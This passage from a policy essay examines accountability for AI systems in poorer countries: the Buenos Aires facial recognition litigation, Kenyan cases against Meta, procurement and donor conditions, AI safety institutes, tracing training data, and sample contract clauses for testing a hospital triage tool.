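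The list of fugitives had at most 40,000 names, according to Amnesty International's *Sensing the Surveillance State* (2026). A technical examination found 15,459 people in the search engine who weren't on the list. Some of the 10 million queries may have been ordinary police work, but ODIA's president told Abel that the requests didn't include a purpose.

Another judge ruled the system's use unconstitutional in September 2022, and an appeal court agreed in April 2023. Before the city could switch the system back on, the appeal court required it to have working oversight bodies, investigate whether the system affected some groups differently, and tell the public how the system worked. The system was still off in 2024 because the parties couldn't agree on how to audit it, according to Biometric Update's *Buenos Aires' controversial facial recognition network remains in limbo*.

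According to Abel, a court has lifted the suspension on condition that someone can audit the system. In October 2026 the parties were still discussing how thorough the audit should be. The simplest kind would feed in test faces and compare the results across groups. A second would examine the data and their effect on privacy, and the most thorough would test each software module separately.

The courts in this case ruled on whose faces the police could search for, and the latest decision bars the supplier from training its own AI on the city's camera footage. But nobody has examined the photographs used to train the software to match faces. If an audit found more false matches for darker-skinned women, for example, that would be a reason to examine those photographs. The supplier has said it can't provide any information because it only holds a licence to another company's product. Costa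 argues in *Sistema de Reconocimiento Facial de Prófugos* that the 2023 judgment left the purchase of the software and the secrecy around it unexamined.

The city now wants a different supplier, so even a thorough audit of the old software might be of little use in judging its replacement. The judgment also didn't stop governments elsewhere in Argentina. Several provinces have been introducing similar systems, according to Brodersen's *Reconocimiento facial* (2025). Still, the court kept a government's system off for more than four years, a heavier consequence than any of the audits produced on its own.

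### Three Kenyan cases against Meta

A foreign company can argue that a country's courts have no jurisdiction over it, which a city government can't easily do in its own country. *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* (Nothias, 2026) reviews three cases in which Meta, Facebook's owner, has made this argument.

Former content moderators brought two of the three cases. They had reviewed Facebook posts in Nairobi for the outsourcing company Sama, and their complaints include human trafficking, union busting and unfair dismissal. In the third case, two Ethiopians and a Kenyan rights group, the Katiba Institute, say that Facebook promoted incitement to violence during Ethiopia's civil war.

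Kenyan judges have rejected Meta's argument in all three cases. The judge in the first moderator's case did so partly because Meta offers its products to Kenyans and earns advertising revenue from their use. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal let both moderators' cases continue, and in April 2025 the High Court let the Ethiopian case continue. These rulings partly address Kavaarpuo's worry that regulators can't affect a company without a local presence. Kenyan courts can make a company defend itself even if it has no office in Kenya, but people who win damages may still struggle to collect them if the company keeps its money elsewhere.

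None of the cases had reached trial by March 2026, almost four years after the first one began. allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reports that a judge postponed rulings due on 12 February in the moderators' cases. In the Ethiopian case, the High Court asked the Chief Justice to appoint a panel of judges, and Meta sought permission to appeal, according to a press release from Amnesty International, which has joined the case as an interested party.

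The consequences have been modest so far. In June 2023 a judge ordered Sama to keep paying the moderators and Meta to provide them with psychiatric care. Mediation then failed, and in December the court refused to hold Meta in contempt.

No ruling has dealt with training data. The Ethiopian case comes closest, because the claimants want the court to change how Facebook selects posts. Katiba Institute's *Court gives go-ahead for landmark case to stop Facebook spreading murder* lists their demands, which include demoting incitement and hiring enough moderators who know the relevant languages and cultures. If the court agreed, it would be deciding whose judgement Facebook needs to serve Ethiopians, which is close to the question of who should label a dataset.

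### What a public buyer can insist on

Buyers can act before anyone suffers harm, and usually without a new law. A ministry can require local tests, independent evaluation and incident reports in a tender, and a company that objects can decline to bid. In Buenos Aires, where the city didn't do this, nobody could say exactly what it had contracted or who had made it, according to ODIA's president.

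A single buyer may have too little bargaining power. The hospital in Tamale would be one small customer of a Boston start-up, which might rather lose the sale than pay for a test in Ghana. Several hospitals could buy together, or the health ministry could negotiate one set of terms for all of them.

Buyers can also reward developers who take care with their data. Eticas carried out thirteen short assessments of AI projects in Africa and Asia with GIZ, the German development agency. For a Ugandan tool that estimates coffee harvests from photographs, Eticas recommended a better balance of men and women in the training data and removing farmers' identities before any release. Such changes cost little early on, but Galdon Clavell and Magaard observe that a team that made them did not gain a certificate, better access to funding or an advantage in winning contracts. A ministry could change this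 by awarding points for a published evaluation when it compares bids.

Procurement contracts are less effective when the government buying the system is at fault. The police in Buenos Aires chose whom to search for, and the ministry behind the child-welfare system could have released its audit. A contract lets a ministry question its supplier, but citizens can't question the ministry unless they can see the results. Governments also spend little on oversight. Brazil's national AI plan commits about $4.25 billion through 2028, with less than 0.5%, or under about $21 million, going to oversight and governance.

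### Money with conditions

Galdon Clavell and Magaard think funders can act fastest. They estimate that institutions spend $350 million to $600 million a year on AI for development, and that about a dozen of them provide most of it. Those few institutions could change their grant agreements sooner than dozens of parliaments could pass laws. Galdon Clavell and Magaard know of none that yet makes independent evaluation a binding condition of funding. The World Bank's main rules on the environmental and social effects of its projects don't mention AI.

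They ask funders to make five commitments:

1. Require independent evaluation from design onwards, pay for it within the project's budget, and make it stricter for systems with more power over people.
2. Evaluate what happens to people, with help from communities and local experts, instead of testing only the model.
3. Add AI risks to the checks that funders already make on applicants and finished projects.
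4. Guarantee publication in the contract, before anyone knows the findings.
5. Pay for open tests and datasets that work with any company's model.

They also want evaluators based in the countries where the systems run. Their best precedent is the Equator Principles, under which banks have required environmental and social assessments from borrowers since 2003. They say this created a new profession in many poorer countries. The same policy applied to AI would create customers for Eticas.

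The evidence given for this argument also shows two weaknesses in it. First, most public money for AI may not come from these funders. Brazil's plan alone averages about $850 million a year, more than the highest estimate for the dozen institutions together. Second, donors' conditions would affect a grant-dependent project in Malawi more than one that a large government pays for itself.

Funders may also have reasons to withhold an audit. The international institution that had financed the child-welfare system prompted the audit, yet the report was never published. A lender that has praised a project to its board may not want to announce that the project mostly detects poverty. The publication clause therefore has to bind the funder as well as the government, and let the evaluator publish even if both object.

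### Answering to donors or to citizens

A more basic objection is that such conditions would make governments answer to foreign donors instead of their own citizens. A Malawian minister might spend weeks explaining an error rate to officials in Berlin while nurses in Lilongwe heard nothing. The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund set a bad precedent in the 1980s and 1990s, when they made loans conditional on spending cuts and privatisation. Voters who disliked the results couldn't vote out the lenders.

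According to Research ICT Africa's *Moving beyond principle*, the institute's Alison Gillwald said at its 2026 conference that Africa can't succeed by funding its technology through the institutions its strategies are supposed to hold accountable. Gifts from AI companies are an especially clear example. In May 2026 Anthropic and the Gates Foundation announced a $200 million partnership that includes credits for using Anthropic's models in health and education. Galdon Clavell and Magaard welcome the money but warn that many services could come to depend on one company's model, which would be judged by that company's own benchmarks.

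The objection is strong against a condition that lets the donor decide whether a system is good enough, but much weaker against one that requires a government to publish an evaluation in local languages and send it to parliament and the national audit office. Under the second condition, the donor pays for information, and people in the country decide what to do with it. A local university could do the evaluation, and a committee that included nurses and patients could choose what to measure.

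This arrangement would still depend partly on the donor, who could leave for reasons unrelated to the evaluation, and a government that disliked publicity could look for a lender that didn't ask for it. Such conditions are a reasonable way to start where no law requires evaluation, but a national law would last longer and would also cover systems that donors don't fund.

### International bodies

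Governments have set up AI safety institutes, which mostly study the most capable general-purpose models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Galdon Clavell and Magaard count eleven members in the institutes' international network, of which only Kenya and Singapore are in the Global South. The institutes have an average budget of about $10 million. Galdon Clavell and Magaard also say that the institutes' mandates don't include monitoring systems already in use. A triage system already in use in Ghana would fall outside the institutes' work even if it misjudged thousands of children.

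The institutes can still produce useful tests. In 2025, members of the network jointly tested how well models' safeguards worked in ten languages, including Swahili and Telugu. But most of the institutes rely on developers to cooperate and can't fine one that refuses.

Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, found no such institute in Africa in August 2025, so Kenya had joined the network without one. Only 26.8% of the African states for which they had data showed any concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. They propose an African institute, a yearly forum under the African Union, and an early-warning system with tests in at least 25 African languages. A health ministry could learn from such tests that a model does badly in Hausa, but it would still have to decide whether to stop using the model.

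The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva in July 2026, covers more subjects but has less power over any particular system. It brings governments, companies and civil society together to discuss civilian AI. It can't summon a developer, inspect a dataset or order compensation.

Campaigners used the meeting to ask for more. *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance, 2026) calls for an end to corporate impunity in AI supply chains, fairer rules on data, publicly owned computing power, an end to "AI extractivism", and heavier duties for richer countries, as under climate agreements. Raman Jit Singh Chima of the Association for Progressive Communications, a civil society network, was cautious about building new institutions quickly. In *APC's keynote address at the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance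 2026* (2026), he told delegates that the world was still trying to get digital governance right when the pressure to design AI governance arrived.

### What tracing can prove

The Just AI Fellows want the law to require traceability, which depends on records of where data came from and a way to connect a particular output to particular data.

The records are technically the easy part. A developer can list every file with its source, date, licence and digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. An inspector who has a copy of a recording can then check whether it was in the training data. The Buenos Aires case shows how much a judge can learn from two simple lists. But a record contains only what somebody noted, which for a page from a web crawl is usually the address and date, and seldom who wrote the text or whether they agreed to its use.

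Tracing is also fairly easy when a system looks up documents before it answers, because it can log which ones it used. One project that Eticas assessed with GIZ advises farmers in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar this way. If such a system recommended a banned pesticide, a log could show which crop guide it had retrieved.

Tracing what a model absorbed during training is much harder. In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, released OLMoTrace, which searches the training data of the institute's own models for passages that match an answer word for word. It can do this because the institute publishes all of that data. A match proves that the words were in the training data, but the model might have given the same answer without them.

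To show that data caused an error, researchers have to ask what would happen if the data were different. For a dataset *D* and a group of examples *S* within it,

effect of *S* = error after training on *D* − error after training on *D* without *S*

A positive result means that the examples made the model worse. A bank can measure this directly for a small credit model by retraining it, which takes minutes. Retraining a large language model can cost millions of dollars, so researchers estimate the effect with mathematical tools called influence functions. When Anthropic's researchers applied these to models of up to 52 billion parameters in 2023, they found that the influence on an answer was usually spread over many passages rather than concentrated in one document.

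All these methods look for something in the data, whereas many of the harms in earlier sections came from something missing. No search of the training data can lead from a misheard caller in Sokoto to a recording that nobody made. The useful experiment here is to add the missing material *M*:

effect of the gap = error after training on *D* − error after training on *D* with *M*

Suppose the Nigerian phone line gets 38% of words wrong for Sokoto callers, and 20% after the company adds 50 hours of Sokoto speech to the training data. The gap in the data then accounts for 18 percentage points of error. The rest has other causes, such as poor phone connections or too few added recordings. The experiment also shows roughly what it would have cost to prevent the errors caused by the gap, which a court might want to know when deciding whether the company was careless.

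### Why a cause is not yet a culprit

Even a perfect trace does not answer most legal questions. Suppose the farm advice system recommends too strong a dose of a legal pesticide, a farmer loses her crop, and the log shows that the advice came from an old crop guide. The guide's publisher may have withdrawn it two years earlier. The company running the system may have promised to update its library, and the charity that offers the service may have told farmers that an expert had checked the advice. Galdon Clavell and Magaard raise this problem about the project in Kenya and Bihar, where several organisations supply the data, models and services.

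A court would have to decide who had a duty to keep the guide current, whether that organisation took reasonable care, and whether the farmer would have used the same dose anyway. It might also have to read the contracts between the organisations. Some laws don't require proof of carelessness, including the European Union's new rules on defective products, which cover software sold after 9 December 2026. The injured person must still generally prove that the product was defective and that it caused the damage, though courts can sometimes presume either.

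A claimant may not need to trace a system's output back to its training data. A negligence claim against the hospital in Tamale would rest on the hospital's failure to test the software locally, so the child's family wouldn't have to know which American records had shaped the ranking. A legal duty to keep records is worth having because it makes checking possible, but a duty to test would help more people sooner.

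### Clauses for a contract

A buyer can require both the records and the test by contract. The clauses below are written for the hospital in Tamale, and another buyer would change the patients, the illness and the numbers. The test uses 1,000 past cases, perhaps from several hospitals, including 200 children with severe malaria. If the software recognises 190 of those 200 as urgent, it scores 95%, and its true rate is plausibly between 91% and 97%. The clauses also limit how many other children the software can label urgent, because otherwise it could pass by labelling everyone urgent.

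1. **Assumptions.** The supplier states in writing which patients, illnesses, languages and working conditions its data suit, and which of the hospital's patients they may not suit.
2. **Data record.** The supplier lists the source, place and dates of its training data, says who labelled them, and names the outcome the software predicts. If it uses another company's model, it hands over that company's documentation and says what it doesn't know.
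3. **Local test.** Before nurses rely on the software, an evaluator whom the hospital chooses tests it on 1,000 local cases that the supplier has never seen. It must rank as urgent at least 190 of the 200 children with severe malaria, and no more than 200 of the 800 other children. The evaluator reports results by age, sex and home district, and names any group too small to assess.
4. **Access.** The supplier obtains from its own suppliers every permission the evaluator needs. It may not refuse access on the ground that another company owns the software.
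5. **Publication.** The evaluator publishes the results within 60 days. The supplier, the hospital and any funder may ask it to remove patients' details and security information, but may not block or delay the rest.
6. **Changes and reuse.** The supplier reports any change to the model, its data or its thresholds, and the evaluator repeats the test before the hospital uses the new version. The supplier may not train on the hospital's records without a separate written agreement.
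7. **Consequences.** If the software fails, the hospital stops using it and withholds 30% of the fee until it passes. If a statement under clause 1 or 2 proves false, the supplier refunds the fee and covers any compensation the hospital owes to patients harmed as a result.
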